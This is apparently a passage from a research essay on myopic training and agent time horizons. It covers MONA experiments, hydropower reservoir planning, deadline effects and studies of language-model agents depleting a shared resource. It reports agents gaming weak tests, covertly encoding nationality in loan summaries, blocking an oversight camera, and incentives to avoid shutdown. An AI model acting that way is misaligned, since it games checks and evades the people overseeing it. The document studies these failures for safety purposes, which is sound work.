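They also prove that a MONA agent behaves optimally if its approval equals the value that an optimal planner would place on the resulting situation. If the approval instead reflects the value of continuing with an expert's usual behavior, the agent does at least as well as the expert. These results assume that training works perfectly and that reward measures what the designers want.

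### The experiments

In two of the three main experiments, the agent was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model that had to complete a task in two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward from the second step influence what the agent learned to do in the first.

In the first task, the agent wrote ten tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Because Gemini was already good at such tasks, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

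The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were too easy. When the task was to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests that neither agent saw in training. The pattern held across ten training runs of each kind.

In the second task, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

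The ordinary agent scored higher than that by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities and kept everything else the same, its score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities did not change its score.

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the agent's approval depended on the result. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy.

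### Varying the horizon

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is the most relevant to intermediate horizons because the researchers varied how far ahead the agent looked. The agent moves around a small grid and earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both.

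With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. With less accurate approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and with no approval it needed one to do the task at all. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, agents could look further ahead without blocking it. The safe horizon therefore depended on how many steps it took to block the camera, much as whether a stock survives in the doubling model depends on how many steps the agent needs to exhaust it.

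Camera Dropbox supports the objection to the reader's argument. Its reward didn't match what the designers wanted, so a longer horizon made bad behavior more likely, and planning over the whole game did not restore good behavior.

Intermediate horizons can be the worst in other environments. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step decision in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the path with the highest total reward, 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the other path and gets −91, while one that considers the whole future also gets 91. The example doesn't show that this pattern is common.

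*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the results that the MONA researchers had released for neural-network agents. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

Those agents had nearly ideal approval, computed from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced it with approval from simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behavior. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

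None of these experiments measured resource use. Camera Dropbox comes closest, if its two boxes count as a fixed stock, because the cheating agents used both boxes and the others left one. But the second box had no later use, and nobody else needed it. An experiment on depletion would have to record how much an agent took at each step and how much remained for others.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction task in which two agents competed to buy goods. They expected agents trained across several auctions to take turns winning at very low prices, and myopic agents to bid up to their limits. Instead, both kinds bid up to their limits. The researchers called the result inconclusive and suspected problems with the training setup.

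### How much an agent can do in one step

MONA doesn't address harm that an agent can do in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. A weak agent might be allowed long steps, but they think the limit could be strict and hard to determine for an agent far more capable than humans. This limit is the reader's turning point, measured by step size instead of horizon length.

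An overseer can more easily judge what shorter steps will do, but they also make the agent depend more on the overseer's foresight. An agent trained this way is unlikely to discover plans that no overseer would think of, including very good ones. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo, the Go program that made a winning move experts at first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring could still catch most reward hacking.

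Emptying the bank account discussed earlier takes a single transfer, so there is no multi-step plan for MONA to discourage. Approval can train the agent not to make the transfer, but operators would still need a withdrawal limit in case the training fails.

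## What an agent leaves at its deadline, and what its successors do

An agent with a deadline can look after a resource for years and still have a reason to use it up on the last day. A discounting agent with no deadline may leave the same resource alone indefinitely. The outcome also depends on who takes over when an agent stops and whether another resource is available.

### Deadlines and discount factors

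Suppose a stock of 16 units yields 2 units at every step while it stays intact. At any step, the agent can take the whole stock instead of that step's yield, but it gets nothing afterward. Each unit is worth 1 point to the agent.

To a discounting agent, leaving the stock intact forever is worth

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1−γ).

This is more than 16 if γ is above 0.875, which corresponds to a horizon of more than eight steps. An agent below that threshold takes the stock at once, while one above it preserves the stock permanently because it faces the same choice at every step.

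An agent with a fixed window of *T* steps and no discounting collects the yield of 2 for *T* − 1 steps and then takes the whole stock for 16, earning 2(*T* − 1) + 16 in total. It waits because it can collect the yield at each earlier step and still take the stock later. At the last step, it takes the stock because leaving it would earn only 2.

| Agent | When it takes the stock | Total it collects | What it leaves |
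|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | first step | 16 | nothing |
| γ = 0.9 | never | 2 per step, indefinitely | 16 |
| Window of 1 step | first step | 16 | nothing |
| Window of 10 steps | tenth step | 34 | nothing |
| Window of 1,000 steps | thousandth step | 2,014 | nothing |

The agent with γ = 0.9 leaves the whole stock even though its horizon is only ten steps, while the agent with 1,000 steps leaves nothing. A longer window only postpones the loss. A shorter window reduces the agent's own total, but nobody else gets the difference, because the yield stops when the stock is gone.

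Operators could remove the deadline by stopping the agent at random. A 10% chance of stopping after each step works like a γ of 0.9, so the agent leaves the stock intact even though it runs for only ten steps on average. But with a 20% chance of stopping, the agent takes the stock at once. The agent also has a deadline again if it finds out that the current step is its last.

A limit on extraction capacity also helps. Suppose each unit of the stock yields an eighth of a unit per step, and the agent can take only one unit per step. When eight or more steps remain, a unit yields at least as much if left alone, so the agent gains by taking units only in the last seven steps. It takes seven units and leaves nine, however long the window was.

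### Why hydropower plans empty the reservoir

Engineers who plan electricity generation face the same end effect. A company with a reservoir can generate power from the water, which is free, or from fuel it has to buy. Its computer model calculates the cheapest way to meet demand over a set period, such as a week. Water left in the reservoir at the end of the week has saved no fuel within the plan, so the cheapest plan uses it up. As *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019) explains, such a plan almost always ends with no stored energy unless planners add something to prevent it.

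Planners can add a rule about the reservoir's final level. The model in *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019) requires every reservoir to finish at the level where it started. Alternatively, they can credit the plan for the water it leaves, using a water value. This is the future cost that one more unit of stored water would save. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) describes storage targets as hard boundaries and water values as soft guidance. If the water needed to generate one megawatt-hour is worth $40, the company uses it to replace gas power that costs $60 per megawatt-hour and saves it when the alternative costs $25.

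Planners set water values in several ways. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) multiplies the energy in the water by the average electricity price over the period. *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods into rules of thumb, predictions from trained models and mathematical optimization. Optimization methods typically start at the end of a much longer period and work backward, calculating the cost of meeting the remaining demand at each storage level.

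Girard (2026), in *Exact value functions and sensitivities for energy storage by fast Legendre transforms*, simulated one Norwegian reservoir through a dry year to measure how much the value of leftover water matters. The model planned one week at a time, and its only information about later weeks was the value of the water left at the end of the week. The table compares the year's cost with that of a plan made with the whole year known in advance.

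| Value of water left at the end of each week | Extra cost over the year |
|---|---|
| Exact value for that year | practically none |
| Average over 11 weather years | 0.25% |
| Average that excludes the dry year itself | 3.07% |
| No value | 57.7% |
| Value from a single wet year | 69.7% |

An imperfect value for the remaining water removed most of the extra cost, but a badly wrong one was worse than none. Extra water is worth almost nothing in a wet year, so the model that used a wet-year value drained the reservoir too far. These figures come from one reservoir in one unusually dry year, when running out of water is especially expensive.

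The value also matters more when more can be stored. *Stochastic inflows and seasonal water value at Manantali* (2026) compares water values with greedy release, which ignores later needs, for the Manantali dam in Mali. Water values improved results by 1.5% when the reservoir could hold a tenth of an average month's inflow, and by 17% when it could hold four months' worth.

Planners can also avoid the end effect by carrying out only the first part of each plan and then replanning, so they never reach the part that empties the reservoir. In the earlier example, an agent that always looked ten steps ahead would keep planning to take the stock in the tenth step but never take it.

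Replanning works only if each plan looks far enough ahead to include the benefit of waiting. *Price formation without fuel costs* (2024) uses four-day plans that overlap by two days. These are too short to justify keeping energy in storage for a windless spell several weeks away, so the model also gives long-term storage a fixed value. *How long is long enough?* (2024) provides a test in which planners make the plan twice, once ending with storage at its lowest possible level and once at its highest. The plan covers a long enough period if both versions can reach the same storage level at the end of the early steps that planners will carry out.

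An AI agent with a real deadline gets no new plan, so it carries out the last step too.

### Learning agents near a time limit

Trained agents can discover the end effect on their own. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a task called the Last Moment problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, where it gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump.

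The researchers saw similar behavior in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When they included the remaining time in its input, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the 300-step limit, which they called a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the simulation ended before a fall could reduce its reward.

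An agent can time its last move only if it knows how much time is left. In the Last Moment problem, the best an agent without a clock can do is stay put. Hiding the clock might therefore help protect a resource, but it often made training less stable and performance worse. An agent may also be able to work out the time from other clues, such as how far it has traveled.

Pardo and colleagues recommend a different approach for tasks that should continue after the time limit. Training treats the limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the future reward the agent could have collected from its final state. An agent at step *t* then maximizes

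rewards up to step *T* + γ^(*T*−*t*) × value of the final state.

With this change, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

The added term works like a water value, but it covers everything that would help the agent earn rewards later. It therefore restores the long horizon that a safety-minded designer may have wanted to remove. An agent trained this way would have reason to leave water in the reservoir, but also to build more reservoirs and avoid shutdown.

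### Taking risks near the end

A short horizon can also make an agent more willing to take risks. Pardo and colleagues tested an agent that was stuck behind a queue of cars and had to reach an exit before time ran out. Waiting had a 50% chance of moving it forward, while overtaking had an 80% chance but also a 10% chance of causing a crash. When told how much time remained, the agent learned to adjust how often it overtook.

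Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyze agents that must stop when their budget reaches zero. In their example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's goodwill. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one removes 20 and a very dissatisfied one removes 100. The assistant has three options:

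| Option | Possible results | Average reward | Average if it can lose only 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the moderate answer when it has plenty of goodwill. But with 10 points and one exchange left, it picks the very detailed answer, because it can't lose more than 10 points and the user bears the rest of the loss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability.

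Such an agent is more careful when its horizon is longer, because it would lose more future rewards if it were stopped. The researchers calculated that an agent with a low budget takes the risky option when the task lasts 100 steps but not when it lasts 200. They also prove that low budgets make agents take more risks near the end of a task and be more cautious when a long task lies ahead. These results describe perfectly rational agents that know the odds, and real AI agents may behave differently.

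Larger penalties don't solve the problem, because an assistant with 10 points would still lose only 10 if a very dissatisfied user removed 1,000 points instead of 100. To change its choice, the designers would have to make the safe option more attractive, for example by raising the reward for a neutral user above 9.

### Paying an agent for what it leaves

Designers could apply the idea of a water value to an agent with a deadline by rewarding it for whatever remains. Suppose the agent with the stock of 16 earns *p* points for each unit left at its deadline. At the last step, leaving the stock earns 2 + 16*p* and taking it earns 16, so the agent leaves it if *p* is above 0.875. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent is still running, so it gives the agent a reason to preserve the stock but not to outlast its deadline.

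If the designers set *p* at 0.8, the agent takes everything, just as it would without a payment. Because its reward is proportional to what it gets, a price even slightly below the threshold doesn't reduce how much it takes.

The reward for leftover resources can also be too high. In the model in *Management strategies for hydropower plants* (2023), missing water costs more than using it could earn, so the best strategy always ends with a full dam. Similarly, an agent with a budget of computing time might do no work if unused hours earned more points than finished tasks. If it could also acquire units elsewhere for 0.5 points each and earn 0.9 points for each one it left, it would acquire as many as possible before the deadline. Limiting the reward to the original 16 units would remove this incentive.

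The right price also changes with circumstances. Chen and colleagues note that extra water is worth little when a reservoir is nearly full, because some of it may spill, but a lot before a dry season. They blame undervalued water for critically low storage at California's Shasta Dam in 2021. The overseer in the fishery example avoided this problem by paying more for each remaining fish when fish were scarce.

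A wrong price can go unnoticed for years. In *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts*, Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia (2026) studied Brazil, where official forecasts have long overestimated how much water will reach the reservoirs. If planners expect plenty of water later, they put a lower value on the water they have now. In a simplified model, the researchers prove that this optimism never reduces the amount of water released today and may increase it.

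They then used a detailed simulation of the Brazilian system to compare water values based on the official forecasting method with values based on a corrected version. They tested both on the same 2,000 rainfall scenarios, which had no optimistic bias. Under the official method, the average cost over five years was about seven times as high as under the corrected one, and the system had to cut off some customers in 10.3% of scenarios instead of 0.9%.

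The error did the most damage in dry periods. In wet periods, both methods gave water a low value, so they led to similar decisions. Brigatto and colleagues warn that a run of wet years can make a biased forecast look accurate. Similarly, designers who tested an agent only when resources were plentiful might not discover that they had undervalued those resources.

A reward or penalty for what an agent leaves behind protects only the things it covers. An agent that earned points for the water it left would have no reason to maintain the turbines. Penalties for missing stock are also limited because they can't take more from an agent than it has, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues pointed out.

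### A new copy every day

A deadline limits one agent's interest in the future, but its operators may start a new copy the next morning. One participant in the discussion of the one-day money-maximizing agent argued that daily copies would do better if each prepared gains for the next, for example by setting up a profitable trade.

Suppose ten copies run one after another, each for ten steps, starting with a stock of 16. If the first copy takes the stock, it earns 34 points and the other nine earn nothing. If every copy leaves the stock, each earns 20, for a total of 200.

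The participant compared an agent that maximizes one day's return with an agent that maximizes ten days' return and expects a new copy of itself to start each day. Over 100 days, the second agent would earn a higher average daily return, because each copy benefits from what earlier copies did. Training an agent on daily returns might therefore produce the second kind.

Another participant replied that today's agent gains nothing from helping tomorrow's, because its score covers only today. Tomorrow's agent can't return the help, and it can check what its predecessor left, use it, and leave nothing for the next copy. In the example, any copy that finds the stock intact earns 34 by taking it and 20 by leaving it.

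The first participant is right about which series of copies earns more, and the second about what each copy gains from its own choice. Training could favor either behavior, depending on what it compares. If it scores each copy separately from the same starting point, the copy that takes the stock wins 34 to 20. If it compares whole series, the copies that leave the stock win 200 to 34. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly argues that the usual training methods encourage agents to exploit one another, but that selecting among whole strategies could encourage them to cooperate. Operators who kept the trading system with the best yearly profit would be selecting among whole series, even if each copy had trained on daily profit.

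A participant also suggested that a trading agent could set traps, so that any successor that abandoned the agent's strategy would lose money. Others doubted that an agent could do this with ordinary stock trades.

### Why a myopic agent might not press the button

Copies might also cooperate because of how they reason. In the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing adds 1 point to the current round's score and subtracts 10 from the next round's. Suppose a separate agent plays each round and cares only about its own score. It might reason that its predecessor was almost identical and probably made the same choice. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, it probably gets 0. Refraining therefore looks 9 points better, although the agent can't change what its predecessor did.

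This reasoning is called superrationality. Causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, instead recommends taking the stock. The argument is also weaker if the agent can see what its predecessor did. A copy that finds the stock intact knows that the previous copy left it, so taking the stock now would not be evidence that the previous copy took it. Some decision theories still recommend leaving it, because every copy does better if all of them follow that policy.

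Uncertainty can have a similar effect. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after round 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which round it is in won't press the button if it thinks the chance that it is past round 1,000 is above 10%, because it might be one of the agents that lose points.

*Open Problems with Myopia* treats not pressing the button as the dangerous choice, because an agent that gives up reward now for more reward later resembles one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals afterward. It suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory" that would make agents always exploit their own copies. These agents would press the button every time, but they would also take the whole stock at the end of the first window.

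A series of cooperating copies behaves much like one patient agent. It may preserve a stock that yields something every day, but it may also build up resources over many windows. Operators could discourage this cooperation by running a different agent each day, as the participant who raised the problem suggested. However, they would lose the profits of long-term planning, and each day's agent would again have no reason to leave anything for the next.

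### Roving bandits

Even a very patient agent may use up a stock if it can move on to another. Olson (1993) made a related argument about governments in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. Roving bandits steal whatever they find and leave, so people have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit takes control of a territory and collects taxes instead, so he gains from keeping it productive.

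Olson argued that even a ruler who stays in one place, if they expect to lose power soon, gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would bring in before then. By that rule, a ruler would seize the stock of 16 if fewer than eight steps remained. A ruler who knew exactly when their rule would end could do better by collecting the yield first and seizing the stock at the last step.

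The blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument treats a stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, and cites Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who don't fit. A secure ruler has a reason to protect what they can tax, but may have other aims.

Fisheries are a closer comparison for resource use. Johannes (1978) describes traditional fishing rights in Oceania that extended from the beach to the outer edge of the reef. Whoever controlled an area had a reason to fish in moderation, because they would also get the later catches.

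A fishing fleet that can sail elsewhere has much less reason to limit its catch. Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006), in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, warned that fishing can deplete stocks faster than regulators can respond. A small local stock may disappear before anyone notices a problem, according to a passage from their article quoted in the blog post *Marine resources and property rights* (2006). Better harvesting and transport technology makes the damage worse, according to the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries*, which gives Maine's sea urchins as an example of a boom and bust driven by distant markets. Urchin fisheries around the world collapsed one after another, including Maine's.

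Patience doesn't prevent this, as the stock of 16 shows. Suppose the agent can reach a fresh stock of the same size at every step. It earns 16 points per step by using up each one and only 2 by staying with the first, so it moves on even if it doesn't discount future points. If travel limited it to one stock every nine steps, it would average about 1.8 points per step by moving, and a sufficiently patient agent would stay. With 100 stocks within easy reach, a patient agent that could hold only one at a time would use up 99 and live off the last, while an agent with γ below 0.875 would use up all 100.

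An agent with a ten-step window collects 34 units if it has one stock, but 160 if it can reach a new one at every step. Ten agents of the second kind, each starting where the previous one stopped, would use up 100 stocks and collect 1,600 units. None of them would have to plan more than one step ahead, invest in anything or help its successor. The short window doesn't change how much they take in total, because the operators keep starting new agents and the agents keep finding new stocks.

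Limits on each stock may also come too late. If overseers need 20 steps to notice an empty stock and respond, the agents will have emptied about 20 stocks by then. Berkes and colleagues called for institutions with broad authority and a global perspective. For an AI agent that can open a new account whenever it exhausts the old one, the equivalent would be a limit on its total use across all accounts. That limit would also have to apply to its successors.

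## How AI agents treat a shared resource

An agent may use up a resource it will need later even if it has no deadline and nowhere else to go. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a language model a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity running for as long as the simulation lasted. When energy was scarce, the copies usually emptied the reserve and then had to manage without it.

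### The energy reserve

Each agent runs a household that produces electricity by day and uses it at night. The household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare each day and needs 10 kWh each night, so it is short by 2.75 kWh. It can store its daytime surplus in its own battery or add it to the reserve. At night it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand and request energy from the reserve. If the reserve can't meet all the requests, every household gets the same fraction of what it asked for and buys the rest, called fallback energy, from the utility grid at a high price.

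The reserve regrows by the same rule as the fish population described earlier, so it gains the most each day when it is half full and nothing when it is empty. Capacity starts at 60 kWh and falls slightly with heavy use, or faster if the reserve gets very low. Each run begins with the reserve half full, at 30 kWh.

Together, the four households are short by 11 kWh a night. The researchers kept this demand fixed, varied the growth rate *r*, and measured scarcity as the ratio of demand to peak regrowth. At a ratio of 0.8, the reserve can replace up to 13.75 kWh a day, more than the households need. At 1.2, it can replace only 9.17 kWh. Even then, the households could sustain the reserve indefinitely if each cut its use by about half a kilowatt-hour a night.

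The agents' prompt included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's actions, and they received no record of earlier rounds. They didn't know that each run would last 24 rounds, so they couldn't plan to empty the reserve in the last one.

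### When the agents emptied it

The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in six conditions, running each model 10 times per condition, for 180 runs in all. They measured depletion by the reserve gap, which is the reserve's average shortfall below the required level (half its capacity) at the end of each round, as a fraction of that level. Rounds that end above the required level count as zero. The gap would be 0.5 if the reserve ended every round at half the required level, or if it stayed at the required level for 12 rounds and was empty for the other 12.

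| Ratio of demand to peak regrowth | Peak regrowth per day | Gap, GPT-5.4-mini | Gap, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Gap, Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents depleted almost none of the reserve at ratios up to 1.0. Above 1.0, all three models overused it, and every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run of the same model at 1.0. At 1.2, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs in the table, with the average round ranging from 14 to 20 across models. An empty reserve regrows only if agents contribute their own energy, and they never restored it.

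At a ratio of 1.2, households in every model's runs bought over 93% of their fallback energy in the later rounds, 13 to 24. The Gemini households bought about 40 kWh of it per run, compared with 6.5 kWh at a ratio of 1.0. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the behavior self-defeating because the agents that had to buy this energy were the same ones that had overused the reserve.

All of these runs used low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model thinks before it answers. The researchers repeated the 1.2 condition with high effort. More thinking clearly helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap rose to 0.463 and Grok's to 0.581, but neither increase was statistically significant.

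### What patient and impatient users would do

To see whether the depletion was avoidable, the researchers calculated how ideal users would behave under the same rules. In one calculation, a single planner chooses a policy for all four households and counts all their costs. In the other, each household responds to the others and counts only its own costs, as in open access. Each kilowatt-hour of fallback energy costs 1 point, and each kilowatt-hour of use switched off costs half a point.

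| Discount factor γ | Horizon in rounds | Open-access gap at a ratio of 1.1 | Open-access gap at a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.91 | 11 | 0.211 | 0.440 |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.93 | 14 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| 0.94 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Self-interested households sustain the reserve when γ = 0.95 but deplete it when γ = 0.90. The planner sustains it at both values. At these settings, then, impatience leads to depletion only when self-interested households share the reserve.

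A rough calculation shows why. Suppose every household switches off half a kilowatt-hour a night, which costs it 0.25 points a night and keeps the reserve going. If the households instead take everything they need, they pay nothing for about 13 nights. Once the reserve is empty, each has to switch off 2.75 kWh a night, at a cost of 1.375 points. Restraint is cheaper for the group if

γ^13 × 1.375 > 0.25,

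which requires γ above about 0.88. A planner with γ = 0.90 therefore conserves the reserve. A household acting alone pays the full cost of its own restraint but shares the energy it saves with three others, so it has to be more patient before it holds back.

A planner with γ well below 0.88 would presumably deplete the reserve too, just as a sufficiently impatient sole owner of a fishery would harvest the last fish. The study's exact thresholds also depend on two simplifications. The calculations cover only policies that stay the same in every round, and they assume the simulation never ends.

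The models' gaps fell within the range for impatient self-interested users. GPT's gaps were between those for γ = 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's near those for 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude from the level of the reserve that the models "behave like impatient optimisers".

### Asking for whatever is missing

This resemblance doesn't show that the models had short horizons. The researchers did not vary or measure the models' horizons, and the discount factor appears only in the calculations for ideal users. They acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve regrows, or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern.

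A household that doesn't plan at all would also fit. Suppose each household stores its whole surplus and then requests everything its battery can't supply, whatever the state of the reserve. Applying the study's equations to this rule gives almost exactly the gaps that Grok produced:

| Condition | Grok-4.3 | Households that always request everything they lack | Self-interested users with γ = 0.90 |
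|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.1 | 0.355 | 0.36 | 0.356 |
| Ratio of 1.2 | 0.576 | 0.58 | 0.582 |
| Ratio of 1.2, faster regrowth and higher demand | 0.717 | 0.72 | 0.193 |

The rule also explains why the trouble starts just above a ratio of 1.0. Up to that point, the reserve can replace everything the households lack. For the same reason, a large enough fishery in the model of Danassis and colleagues survives even if every agent fishes at maximum effort.

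The last row comes from a condition with a higher growth rate and higher demand. When the reserve grows faster, restraint brings benefits sooner, so self-interested users with γ = 0.90 hold back and the gap is much smaller. Grok did not hold back, and GPT and Gemini both had gaps of 0.630. An ideal user would need a horizon of less than ten rounds to do as badly. Grok's results therefore fit either a very short horizon or no planning, and the experiment doesn't show which.

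GPT's and Gemini's agents followed the rule less closely than Grok's. In the first 12 rounds at a ratio of 1.2, the rule would lead the households to request 1.11 times peak regrowth on average. Grok's agents requested exactly that, GPT's 1.04 times and Gemini's 1.48 times. GPT's agents held back a little, but not enough to keep their requests within peak regrowth. Gemini's could request so much only because they kept less of their surplus in their own batteries.

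### Long-run harm from short-sighted agents

Safety methods such as MONA use myopia to keep a single agent from carrying out harmful plans that take several steps. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that if many agents focus on the present and draw on the same resource, they can still cause long-run harm as a group, even though none of them plans it.

In the energy simulation, someone who reviewed one agent's requests would see an ordinary household meeting its needs. A household that lacks 2.75 kWh asks for 2.75 kWh. At a ratio of 1.2, that is about half a kilowatt-hour more than its sustainable share, and the excess is less than 2% of what the reserve held at the start.

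The study doesn't test MONA, because the researchers didn't train the models with it or instruct them to be myopic. An overseer could also discourage overuse by giving less approval to large requests when the reserve is low. Whether this worked would depend on whose future costs the overseer counted. If every household had its own overseer with γ = 0.90, and each overseer considered only its own household's later costs, the overseers would approve the requests that empty the reserve at a ratio of 1.2. With the same γ, overseers that counted all four households' costs would approve only enough to sustain the reserve.

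### One learner or many

Experiments with learning agents also suggest that whether a resource is shared can matter as much as how patient the agents are. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses an apple-picking game similar to Gathering, except that agents can exhaust the supply. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and if agents pick every apple in an area, none grow back there until the game restarts.

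An agent playing alone learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. Groups of agents did not. For about the first 900 games of training, they moved around clumsily and the apples remained plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples, and each picked as fast as it could, which left them all worse off. At the worst point, they stripped the map about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

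After about 1,500 games, the harvest began to recover because the agents learned to tag one another with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps. With fewer agents picking at once, the apples could grow back, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. With the beam disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable behavior.

In another version, only one of 12 agents could use the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, collecting more apples than they did. Like the owner of a fishery, it could expect to benefit from the apples it left. People who favor short horizons worry about this combination of looking after a resource and taking control of it.

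The lone agent and the groups used the same learning method, so a difference in patience probably does not explain their different results. However, the lone agent played on a smaller map.

Removing the other users doesn't always prevent overuse. *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, 2024) studied agents that have to learn within a single lifetime. The stock starts with 500 units per agent and grows by 0.5% per step, or 2.5 units at first. An agent needs 2 units per step to survive but can take up to 5, so it can live off the growth indefinitely, but not if it always takes the maximum.

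Most lone agents without a memory learned to take as much as possible, used up the stock and died. One type of learner survived all 1,000 steps in 16% of runs, and the researchers describe these survivors as lucky because they had failed to learn the greedy strategy. When the researchers gave agents a record of the last 25 steps, the agents could notice the stock falling, and lone agents often cut back in time to sustain it.

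Memory helped groups much less. When ten agents of one type shared a stock, they survived the full 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs. These runs were three times as long as the lone agents' runs, so the survival rates aren't directly comparable. But the grouped agents also kept taking too much while the stock was healthy and cut back too late.

What an agent can observe may therefore affect depletion separately from how much it values the future. The households in the energy study saw the current level of the reserve but no record of earlier levels, which may have made the decline harder to notice. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021), a single agent learned to harvest a regrowing stock. Its best policy depended on how much it valued future rewards (its discount factor), and what it learned also depended on how precisely it could distinguish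 stock levels. Less precise information usually lowered its rewards but sometimes raised them.

### Language models at a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether language models can manage a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake, a pasture or a river. In the lake version, the agents privately choose how much fish to catch each month, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good.

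Together, the agents can take 50 tons a month without reducing the stock. Over 12 months, that gives each agent 120 tons, while emptying the lake in the first month gives each only 20. Each ton left in the lake becomes two tons a month later, so even a very impatient sole owner should conserve the fish if its monthly discount factor, γ, is above 0.5, which corresponds to a horizon of two months.

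Most of the models did badly. Across the three settings, seven of the 13 models in the main comparison kept the resource going for no more than 1.3 months on average. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs and collected an average of 66 units per agent. These models are far weaker than today's, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The follow-up tests are more useful because they suggest why the models failed.

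Much of the agents' difficulty seems to have been working out how much they could safely take. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest without a group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Performance on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long different models' groups lasted. The researchers then added a sentence to the agents' memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and groups lasted four months longer on average. The sentence gave the agents a number they had failed to work out, without changing how much they were supposed to value the future.

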